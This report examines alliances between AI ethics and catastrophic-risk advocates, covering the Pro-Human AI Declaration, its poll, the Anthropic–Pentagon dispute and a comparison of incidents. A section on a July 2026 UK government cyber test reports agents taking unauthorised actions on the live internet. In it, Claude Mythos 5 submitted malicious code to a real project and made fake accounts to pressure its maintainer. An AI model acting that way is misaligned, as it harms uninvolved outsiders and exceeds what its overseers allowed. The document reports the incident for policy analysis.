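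### The meeting in New Orleans

Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, invited the guests, who didn't know who else was coming until they walked into the room. Nguyen's article for The Verge, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), dates the meeting to early January, but the institute's event page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), gives 26 to 28 January. The page lists the institute as host and organiser, so the institute presumably paid for most of the event.

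The organisers deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had endorsed the 23 AI principles that the institute drew up at a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's futures programme, told Nguyen that companies tend to dominate such events because of their size and money.

The event page has biographies of about 100 people, a dozen of them institute staff. Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon attended from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Guests from the ethics camp included Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project and Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Megan Garcia and other bereaved parents also came, along with union officials, clergy and two researchers from the Heritage Foundation. In his biography,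 Colin McGlynn of the progressive group Demand Progress called the tensions between AI ethics and AI safety "counterproductive for both sides".

The institute wrote the preamble, which contrasts AI tools that serve people with a "race to replace" them. Participants worked out the clauses over several workshops. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft the text but could not attend. According to Nguyen, each clause had at least 94% approval among those present. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the institute chose the guests and the text asks signatories to agree only with "the spirit" of the principles.

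### What the 33 clauses cover

The table sorts the clauses of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) by which group's concerns they mainly reflect. Some clauses could go in more than one row.

| Whose concern | Clauses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk advocates | Humanity stays in control; no race to superintelligence; off-switches; no systems that copy themselves, improve themselves or resist shutdown; independent review of highly autonomous systems; no irreversible loss of future options; no AI that enfeebles its users | 7 |
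| Ethics advocates and digital-rights groups | No monopolies; shared prosperity; no bailouts or exemptions for AI companies; AI that solves real problems; democratic decisions about major changes; free speech and other liberties; data rights; privacy of mental and emotional states; professional duties for AI in fields such as health and law | 9 |
| Child-safety groups | No exploitation of children's attachment; children's right to grow; testing chatbots before release; no addictive design | 4 |
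| Religious and family groups | Protection of family and community bonds; no legal personhood for AI | 2 |
| Shared by both camps | Human power to override AI; honest claims about capabilities; labels on AI content; no AI posing as human; trustworthy AI; no use of AI to escape liability; developer liability; criminal liability for executives; independent safety standards; no undue company influence over the rules; explanations when AI causes harm | 11 |

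Dawn counted 34 principles, probably because the New Orleans version listed the one on honest claims twice.

The clause on superintelligence repeats the two conditions of the October statement, scientific consensus and public support. The testing clause responds directly to the chatbot deaths. It compares chatbots to drugs and would have companies test before release whether a product increases suicidal thoughts, worsens mental illness or escalates a crisis. Because drug trials compare people who take a drug with similar people who do not, the clause, taken literally, would require trials with control groups, which is more than Adam's Law requires. The declaration does not specify who would run the tests or what result would keep a product off the market.

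Only one clause of the declaration combines the two kinds of harm. It would make executives criminally liable both for banned products aimed at children and for systems that cause a catastrophe. The rest mostly lists each camp's demands separately, and nobody had to give anything up to include both sets.

The theme on concentrated power was a concession to the ethics camp, or at least an overdue addition. Sarah Myers West had criticised the 2023 pause letter for ignoring the market power of Google and Microsoft. The declaration opposes monopolies, bailouts and companies' influence over the rules that govern them.

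None of the declaration's 33 clauses mentions discrimination, biased policing or facial recognition, which have been among the ethics camp's main subjects for years. None mentions sexual deepfakes either. The closest clause requires labels on AI content that people could mistake for human work, but a labelled fake can still humiliate the person it shows. In its own statement, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the research arm of the largest American union federation, supported the declaration's spirit but warned of discriminatory outcomes, asked for stronger bargaining rights and rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable.

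The text also takes no position on the questions that had divided advocates in earlier disputes: age checks, whether federal law should override state law, and how easily families should be able to sue.

### Who signed and who stayed out

The institute's launch press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), named about 20 supporters and mentioned more than 100 others. The declaration's website later listed 908 people and 313 organisations. The better-known names are more informative than these totals, which mean little because the list includes a school bus driver, a 12-year-old and several organisations entered twice.

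| Kind of signatory | Organisations | People |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk advocates | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, Pause AI | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Jaan Tallinn, Malo Bourgon |
| Ethics advocates | Center for AI and Digital Policy, Public Citizen, Tech Oversight Project, Tech Equity, Tech Justice Law | Meredith Whittaker, Marc Rotenberg, Meetali Jain |
| Child-safety and youth groups | Heat Initiative, Design It For Us, Parents RISE!, SAVE | Megan Garcia, Joann Bogard |
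| Broker organisations | Encode, Center for Humane Technology | Sneha Revanur, Tristan Harris |
| Unions, religious and political groups | American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, Congress of Christian Leaders, Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Susan Rice, Ralph Nader |

Whittaker's signature is the most significant from the ethics camp. She is president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, and she co-founded the AI Now Institute, which Myers West now helps to run. Whittaker and Bourgon signed as individuals, and neither Signal nor the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is among the organisations on the April 2026 list.

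The declaration easily meets the test that both camps sign the same text. Child-safety groups such as the Heat Initiative and Design It For Us also endorsed a ban on superintelligence, which no law discussed in Sacramento had required of them. But signing demanded very little of them, and even some supporters had reservations. The Project Liberty Institute, which works to give people control of their data, noted beside its signature that the liability provisions "will need elaboration".

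The organisers excluded AI executives from the drafting but allowed them to sign. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and went on to lead Microsoft's AI division, signed later.

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two of the pause letter's sharpest critics, were not on the April list. Gebru's research institute was also absent, as were the AI Now Institute, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Common Sense Media and the Heritage Foundation. EPIC and the American Civil Liberties Union were not on the list either, although each had sent someone to New Orleans.

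None of them appears to have explained publicly why they did not sign. Gebru and Bender's objections to the pause letter would apply again, because the same institute organised the declaration, which treats superintelligence as a real prospect. Some civil rights groups may not have wanted to appear beside Bannon. Two weeks after the launch, EPIC joined Encode and the Center for Humane Technology in asking OpenAI to withdraw its ballot measure, so EPIC's absence does not reflect a refusal to work with the signatories.

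Some critics of the AI industry have started their own projects. In June 2026, the journalist Karen Hao launched the AI Resist List, a public database of lawsuits, worker organising and community campaigns against the industry, according to Tech Policy Press.

### The poll behind the declaration

The institute also commissioned a poll, working with the polling firm Tavern Research, to show that the principles were popular. According to the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely American voters answered online on 19 and 20 February. The institute weighted the responses by gender, race, education, age, 2024 vote and performance on attention checks, some of which asked about invented politicians. The margin of error was 4.7 percentage points.

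The main question described two visions of AI. In the first, AI serves people rather than replacing them, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrations of power, children and relationships are protected, privacy is strong, and companies answer for harm. In the second, progress is fast and free of heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and testing, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred the first by 80% to 10%, and Trump voters preferred it by 73% to 14%.

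This is a lopsided choice. The first vision combines half a dozen popular aims, so anyone who likes most of them will pick it. The second lists ways of developing AI but mentions none of the benefits its supporters expect, such as new medicines or higher incomes.

Other questions asked people whether they agreed with a single statement. Seventy-seven percent agreed that companies must not "exploit children or undermine their wellbeing" through AI interactions that create emotional attachment. This statement would be hard to disagree with because "exploit" already implies wrongdoing. People also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Criminal penalties for executives also received 77% support, but that question covered both child-targeted systems and catastrophic harm, so we can't tell which one respondents wanted to punish.

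When a related question gave respondents an alternative, 73% thought that AI should not replace meaningful relationships and that children need extra protection, while 15% preferred to allow AI tutors, coaches or companions if users want them. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that a majority can remain even when respondents are offered an alternative. The wording probably inflates the 77% figure somewhat. To measure by how much, the pollsters would have had to ask a random half of the sample a neutral version of the question.

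The poll is stronger evidence that voters want some regulation than that they support the declaration's particular clauses. 69% agreed with banning superintelligence until scientists consider it safe, 9% disagreed, and more than a fifth had no clear view. The pollsters did not ask people to rank the dangers, and existential risk had come last when researchers tested messages on the public in 2025.

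The press release also misstates the order of the results. Hardin gives 83% for the most popular principle and 77% for the second. In the published results, 85% agreed that humans should be able to understand and override AI, and 83% supported both off-switches and honest claims about what AI can do.

### What the signatories have done since

The largest advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, is the institute's alone. It began in February 2026 in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, and the institute planned to spend up to $8 million on it. In March, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida directed state agencies to work with the institute on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from companion chatbots.

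Signatories have joined forces more directly. Ekō, a campaigning group with 23 million members, is collecting public signatures, which it promises to deliver to policymakers and company executives (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026). The Pro-Human AI Coalition brings together more than 50 organisations that want to coordinate their work on state, federal and international policy. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, and Frank McCourt, the founder of Project Liberty.

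The third is Humans First, which signed the declaration and organises locally. Its staff include Joe Allen, who used to report for Bannon's show *War Room*, and organisers from the left. The group held nine town halls in its first weeks of touring and asked politicians to refuse money from eleven large AI companies and their major investors. It also backed a Florida bill that would bar children from having companion chatbot accounts without a parent's permission.

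That bill shows how two of the declaration's promises, child protection and privacy, can conflict, and the declaration offers no way to choose between them. Spitfire News, a newsletter critical of the group from the left, pointed out that such laws can lead companies to demand identity documents from everyone, including adults. At the New York town hall, nearly everybody raised a hand when asked whether they worried about mass surveillance.

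The signatories do not appear to have brought a lawsuit or a bill as a group yet. Public Citizen and the Young People's Alliance both opposed the federal preemption draft in June, but they had worked on preemption before the declaration. That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose vice president Justin Bullock had signed the declaration, endorsed the federal CHATBOT Act alongside the conservative American Principles Project. The bill would give parents more control over children's chatbots, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support Chatbot* (2026).

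Some conservatives prefer a coalition of their own. The Institute for Family Studies, one of the declaration's first supporters, also sits on the policy council of the Alliance for a Better Future, with the Heritage Foundation and the American Principles Project. Fox News reported that the alliance expected to spend at least eight figures in 2026 to promote the concerns of parents and workers.

### Whether child safety is a vehicle

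Opponents of regulation argue that rich donors who fear extinction are using children to win support for their agenda. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed "propaganda money" from effective altruists for Americans' distrust of AI, according to Fortune (2025). His evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to show what effect the donations had.

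*Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, makes a more specific accusation. It identifies two people from the Center for AI Safety, a catastrophic-risk group, as the founders of Humans First, and notes that the center had received more than $12 million from a fund backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The article claims that "safety" is presented to conservatives as protecting children, while the real aim is to control what AI may produce.

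Jeremy Ornstein, a strategist who attended the New Orleans meeting on behalf of the Center for AI Safety and then joined Humans First, told NBC News (*MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*) that the center had incubated the group and given it a loan, which Humans First would repay from individual donations. A loan makes the group less dependent on the center than a grant would, though it still needed the center's money to start.

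The funding does not show that the concern for children is a pretence. The declaration plainly states the ban on superintelligence in its first section, so child-safety groups knew what they were endorsing. Garcia and the other parents had their own reasons to be there, and had been campaigning before the institute invited them. Even The Dossier concedes that Bannon and Beck may sincerely distrust AI, and complains that the organisers "harvested" views they had not created. Allen made a similar point in the movement's defence, telling Nguyen that nobody could "engineer a pro-human movement", only inspire one.

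The evidence is better for a milder version of the charge, that catastrophic-risk advocates emphasise children partly because it wins support. Connor Leahy had openly recommended starting with deepfakes because the cause was popular, and Hardin's press release quotes Aguirre on harmed children before mentioning any danger from superintelligence. Emphasising a popular cause is ordinary politics, but it gives the donors a large say over which harms get attention.

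Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which signed the declaration, thinks the money pouring into the opposing AI camps has polarised the field, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. She said that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, but that the technology's effects on civil rights need more attention.

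## Two 2026 incidents without child victims

The main incidents that had brought advocates together by early 2026 all centered on children or sexual images. Two later incidents appeared to involve neither. In February, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In July, one of Anthropic's models attacked a real software project during a British government safety test.

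### What Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

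In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department and its partners. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the limits. Anthropic pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

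The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February and gave a different reason for each of the two limits. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore not prevent this kind of surveillance.

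Amodei argued that today's AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, and that proper safeguards do not exist. He thought such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and had offered to help the department make them more reliable. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and he raised no objection in principle to fully autonomous ones.

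### What the government did

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months. About an hour later Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. He accused it of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", a movement that many catastrophic-risk advocates draw on. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

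Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to press accounts in the court record, the operation was the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

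The department's behaviour was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

### How the courts ruled

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously subvert a national security system, and she found Anthropic did not fit that definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising its views on AI, and had given it no chance to respond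 beforehand.

The technical evidence before Lin was one-sided. Once the department has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot reach it, alter it or switch it off. A new version requires a newly trained model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

The other case concerned a 2018 law on federal purchasing, which only the federal appeals court in Washington could review. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the court upheld the exclusion by 2 votes to 1 on 25 September. The majority read the law as covering "any person" who might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as intended, whatever the person's motives. The lack of a remote off switch did not reassure the judges, because Anthropic shapes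 each new version through training and the department cannot use old versions for ever.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law targeted deliberate, deceptive acts and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces the terms of its contract. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts could both be right about the designation, because the laws define the risk differently. The majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The courts disagreed more directly about motive. The Washington judges thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, while Lin thought it wanted to make an example of a critic. Retaliation was easier to see in Lin's case because she was also ruling on the much broader bans of 27 February,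 which Trump and Hegseth had announced with attacks on the company's politics.

The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin's judgment struck down the designation under the other law and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. A related government appeal was still open in October, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

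### Who took sides

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute responded for the catastrophic-risk camp on 27 February, the day after Amodei's refusal. In *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), he commended Anthropic, OpenAI and researchers at several AI companies for insisting on human control over killing. He asked lawmakers to make the two limits law, so that people's safety and rights would not depend on "a company's internal policy". Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei reportedly called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

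The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *DoW vs. Anthropic* qualified the institute's support by also raising doubts about Anthropic's commitment to its own safety pledge. Still, the institute had reacted within a day to a dispute with no child victim, whereas no catastrophic-risk group had led the joint letters about Grok a few weeks earlier.

Outside organisations could present arguments to the judges by filing amicus briefs. The table lists the main filers in the two cases.

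| Kind of filer | Names | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics advocates | American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) | Anthropic |
| Ethics advocates and human-rights groups | Tech Justice Law Project, Access Now, Center for Constitutional Rights, Abolitionist Law Center, Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations | Neither |
| Digital-rights and free-speech groups | Electronic Frontier Foundation, Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), Cato Institute | Anthropic |
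| Technology industry | TechNet, Computer & Communications Industry Association, Chamber of Progress, Microsoft | Anthropic |
| AI company staff | Employees of OpenAI and Google, in a personal capacity | Anthropic |
| Union and religious figures | American Federation of Teachers, Catholic theologians and ethicists | Anthropic |
| Former officials | Retired military officers, national security officials, 149 former judges | Anthropic |
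| Conservative policy group | A senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute | Government |

No group that works mainly on catastrophic risk appears in the table. The Washington docket and the first week of entries in the California case list no brief from the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI or the broker organisation Encode. Some of the OpenAI and Google employees may have been safety researchers, but they did not file on behalf of the catastrophic-risk camp. The Future of Life Institute works mostly through campaigns and legislation, so its absence from court does not suggest it had lost interest.

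The ACLU and CDT count as ethics advocates here because they work on surveillance, although they also defend free speech. ACLU and CDT (2026) cited their long record of surveillance cases, including *Clapper v. Amnesty International*. The ACLU announced the brief with a warning about forcing AI companies to provide their tools for mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's surveillance limit therefore had support from established ethics advocates.

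Groups could support Anthropic in court without agreeing about AI. FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) brought together the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute and the Chamber of Progress, which had lobbied against California's strictest chatbot bill. TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had opposed SB 53, also backed Anthropic. Business groups have an interest in stopping the government from blacklisting a company over a contract dispute, whatever they think about autonomous weapons.

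O’Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argued that private companies should not dictate the terms of war to the United States. Both camps had to take this objection seriously, because an elected government has a better claim than a technology executive to decide how the country fights. Tegmark replied that Congress should set the limits. This meets the objection, but existing law would leave the department free to make its demands until Congress acted.

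### Why some ethics advocates backed neither side

The Tech Justice Law Project, which had worked on the chatbot suits, joined four other organisations in a brief that supported neither Anthropic nor the government. *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026) argues that the dispute over fully autonomous weapons ignored what the military was already doing with Claude. It concerns semi-autonomous systems, in which software recommends targets and a person approves each strike.

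The groups argue that an army can gain the full speed of AI only by skipping legal checks on its targets. Finding, checking and attacking a target once took days or weeks. AI can combine satellite images and intercepted communications and recommend a target in seconds. The laws of war require commanders to verify that a target is lawful and to weigh the likely harm to civilians, and both take time.

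They also doubt that human approval is much of a safeguard. People tend to accept what a machine recommends, even when it is wrong. The brief cites a study in which 39 of 40 participants followed faulty automated advice that they could have checked.

This reasoning is persuasive when an officer has seconds to approve a target. It is weaker as a general rule, because software could save days of sorting through images without reducing the officer's time for legal review. The groups cite Hegseth's emphasis on speed and his complaint about "stupid" rules of engagement as evidence that American commanders allowed too little time. Those remarks are suggestive, but they do not show how officers reviewed particular strikes.

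The brief also discusses the deaths of children, although the case had not seemed to involve any. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's ban. The groups cite a *Washington Post* report that the US military was still using Claude in its Maven targeting system, where it suggested and prioritised hundreds of targets. They then describe an American missile strike on an Iranian girls' school that killed 175 people, nearly all children between seven and twelve. Reports attributed the strike to outdated targeting data, and the groups' account does not show that Claude recommended the school.

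These organisations asked Lin to remind both parties that the laws of war limit their use of AI. They believed the military's use of Claude could enable serious violations of those laws even with Anthropic's two restrictions in place. Amodei, by contrast, had described Claude's role in intelligence analysis and operational planning as a service to democracy. An ethics advocate could therefore oppose the government's demand and still refuse to treat Anthropic as an ally.

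The Tech Justice Law Project and the Future of Life Institute both referred to simulated war games in which AI models readily chose nuclear strikes, in 95% of simulations according to the brief. The legal groups argued from this that AI is prone to escalate violence, while the institute described it in its newsletter as a terrifying default. War games are a poor guide to what a targeting system would do under military command, but the finding supports both camps' case for keeping humans in charge.

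The dispute produced weak convergence on the scale used for the earlier alliances. Both camps opposed supplying AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but they proposed different remedies and did not sign a common text. Tegmark wanted new legislation, the ACLU and CDT wanted the court to stop the punishment of Anthropic, and the Tech Justice Law Project wanted the courts to recognise limits that already applied to the company as well.

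### The older campaign against autonomous weapons

A stronger partnership on weapons had existed for years. Human Rights Watch and other organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013 to seek a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Eventually 34,000 people signed it, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, according to City News Service's *AI's Red Lines Tested in Anthropic's Showdown With the Pentagon*. In 2017 the campaign hosted the first showing of *Slaughterbots*, a short film made by the institute and Stuart Russell, at a United Nations meeting in Geneva.

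Human-rights groups objected that a machine cannot judge whether an attack is lawful and that nobody may be accountable when it kills the wrong person. The institute's letter warned of an arms race and of cheap weapons that would reach terrorists and dictators. These concerns were all about people the weapons might kill in the near future, so the partners could work together without agreeing about extinction. The alliance predates the 2023 quarrel over the pause letter and did not depend on a single shocking incident.

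The campaign wants a lasting prohibition, whereas Amodei took the milder position of waiting until the technology and its safeguards were good enough. Tegmark praised Anthropic for the principle that AI should never kill without meaningful human control, which is a firmer commitment than Amodei had made.

Governments have discussed such weapons at UN meetings in Geneva for more than a decade, but the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. In 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the Red Cross president, Mirjana Spoljaric, again called for binding restrictions, as they first had three years earlier. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", Common Dreams reported.

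Binding rules could settle part of the argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon if the United States accepted them, but they would not cover domestic surveillance. They might also exclude systems such as Maven, which were the Tech Justice Law Project's main concern, because a person formally approves each strike.

### The July 2026 test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, discovered that AI agents had attacked real people and organisations during one of its cybersecurity tests. According to the institute's summary, quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, researchers had set the same challenge 122 times across several models. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, spread across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them.

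In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

The test conditions were unusual. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that the agents had internet access and that the filters that normally block misuse for hacking were off. Mythos 5 was also available only to invited organisations that used it for defensive security work. The institute therefore warned against treating the test as representative of ordinary commercial use. The attacks were real, but the institute could not say how often the model would behave this way outside such tests.

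A possible defence of the model is that it mistook the real project for part of an exercise. Anthropic had already reported four other incidents in which testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, and Claude then reached real systems. Anthropic said an evaluation partner had mistakenly connected Claude to the open internet in those cases.

The British institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so that kind of mistake does not explain the attacks in its test. Mythos 5 may still have misjudged which targets were real. Anthropic said it planned to assess the transcripts of the British test too.

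After the incident, the institute began building real-time monitoring and tighter network controls, and it searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour.

### Why the responses to the test are hard to trace

Neither camp is known to have organized a letter or campaign about the test, alone or jointly. This is weak evidence that advocates stayed silent, because no record like a lawsuit's docket or a bill's list of supporters shows who commented on a failed safety test. Individual researchers may have discussed the test at length on social media or in newsletters.

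Catastrophic-risk advocates have long warned that capable models might deceive people and act outside their instructions, and here a government body had documented both. The test had also exposed a software developer to an attack without the developer's consent, so ethics advocates could have asked who was responsible for protecting outsiders from such experiments. Both camps could have supported a rule requiring laboratories to contain dangerous tests and notify anyone whom a model targets.

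### How the two incidents differ

| | Pentagon dispute | July test |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Anthropic in the lawsuits; potentially anyone the government watched or targeted; Iranian civilians, according to the Tech Justice Law Project | A software maintainer and other people and organisations that the agents targeted |
| Harm done | Lost business for Anthropic; the refused uses were still a future danger; the legal groups alleged that permitted uses had contributed to deaths | None found |
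| Blame | The government for its demands and reprisals; some ethics advocates also blamed Anthropic | Divided between Anthropic, which trained the model, and the institute, which ran the test |
| Available remedy | Court orders, an act of Congress or an international agreement | Safer training, monitoring and network controls |

The Pentagon dispute shows that advocates in both camps will speak up about an incident that involves no child victim or sexual image. It gave them a recognisable opponent, a public deadline and two demands that ordinary people could understand. But they had no bill to support together, and the Pentagon's main opponent in court was Anthropic, an AI company that many ethics advocates distrusted. Tegmark could praise Anthropic's refusal in a statement without endorsing everything else the company did for the military. Supporting Anthropic in a brief would have been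 harder for the Tech Justice Law Project, which believed that the company was already helping to kill civilians.

Campaigners could make less use of the July test, because the maintainer had refused the code and the institute had published its own failure and begun to correct it. New legislation might still help, because existing rules cover the incident poorly. SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risks, probably would not have required Anthropic to report it, since nobody was hurt and the model had deceived an outsider rather than its developer.

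## What the uniting incidents had in common

The Pentagon's demands on Anthropic and the British safety test drew weaker joint responses than sexual deepfakes and the chatbot-linked suicides did. This difference is not enough to conclude that only harm to children unites the two camps. Some of Grok's sexualised images showed children, and the camps' organisations did not act together on those. The incidents also differed in several other ways.

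### The incidents compared

The table lists five incidents, roughly from the strongest joint response to the weakest. Only deepfakes led groups from both camps to sign the same letter. Ethics advocates and Encode both backed a chatbot bill, AB 1064, but no group that works mainly on catastrophic risk joined them. Members of both camps objected separately to the Pentagon's demands. No joint campaign followed the Grok scandal or the safety test.

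| Incident | Identifiable victim | Documentary evidence | Named company | Harm already happened | Remedy both camps wanted | Shared opponent | Broker organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes, 2023–24 | Yes | The images | No single one | Yes | Criminal penalties, removal and lawsuits | None | Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Chatbot-linked suicides, 2024–25 | Yes | Chat logs | Character.AI, OpenAI | Yes, but the cause is disputed | Testing and liability, but no shared bill | Technology trade associations | Encode, Center for Humane Technology |
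| Pentagon's demands on Anthropic, 2026 | Disputed | Court records | Anthropic, as the target | Disputed | Similar limits, by different means | The Pentagon, for most | None in court |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | Yes | Public posts | xAI | Yes | None proposed jointly | xAI | None visible |
| British safety test, 2026 | A software maintainer | Test transcripts | Anthropic | None found | None proposed jointly | None | None visible |

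The deepfake and chatbot cases both had identifiable victims, documents that anyone could read, and harm that had already happened. The Grok case also had all three but did not produce an alliance, so these features are not enough on their own.

Ethics and catastrophic-risk advocates do not seem to need a specific company as a target to unite. The Grok incident had an obvious target, but the deepfake letters of 2024 had no single one. The advocates also do not seem to need a shared opponent, since Meta, Google, Amazon and X all endorsed the Take It Down Act.

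The two factors that best fit the pattern are a broker organisation and a remedy both camps wanted. Both appear in the top two rows and are missing or doubtful in the others. These cases cannot show which matters more, and brokers often supply the remedy. For example, Encode organised the December 2024 deepfake letter around two existing bills, so groups only had to sign. Andrew Critch's open letter of February 2024 attracted people from both camps with no known broker, but it did make specific demands. This is slight evidence that a broker helps but that a concrete proposal is harder to do without.

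SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risks, supports the same conclusion. Both camps backed it without a shocking incident or identifiable victims. They had a draft text to support, a broker among the bill's sponsors, and trade associations as opponents. Shocking incidents may therefore do more to draw attention to a problem than to bring the two camps together.

Chance could explain much of this pattern. A feature that occurs in exactly two of five incidents has a one in ten chance of falling on the two with the strongest alliances. If seven independent features each occurred in two incidents, the chance that at least one would match those two exactly is about 52%. The real features are not independent, and several occur in more than two incidents, but the calculation shows that a perfect match is weak evidence when there are only five cases.

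A bigger problem is that cases such as deepfakes and chatbot deaths were chosen because the camps seemed to have joined over them. Most of these alliances formed around sympathetic victims, but studying only alliances leaves out the incidents with sympathetic victims that led to none. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2021 paper by AI policy researchers Stix and Maas, mentions one possible example, the campaign against a discriminatory algorithm that Britain used to sort visa applications. The campaign changed policy, but catastrophic-risk groups are not known to have taken part. Wrongful arrests based on facial recognition are another. They have named victims, police records and identifiable suppliers, but they have remained almost entirely a cause of the ethics camp and its allies.

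A fairer test would start with a list of all serious AI incidents over several years. One set of researchers would record each incident's features without knowing who had responded, and another would record which organisations signed or testified. Until somebody does this, any explanations drawn from the table remain unconfirmed.

### Focusing events and the Grok scandal

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a disaster that pushes a problem onto the public agenda. John Kingdon's original concept was broad, covering crises, powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland narrowed it so that researchers could study it systematically, and in *After Disaster* he compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. By his definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular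 place or group, or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time.

The Grok scandal fits this definition well. The images appeared in public threads within days of one another, officials could see them as soon as anyone else, and governments responded within weeks.

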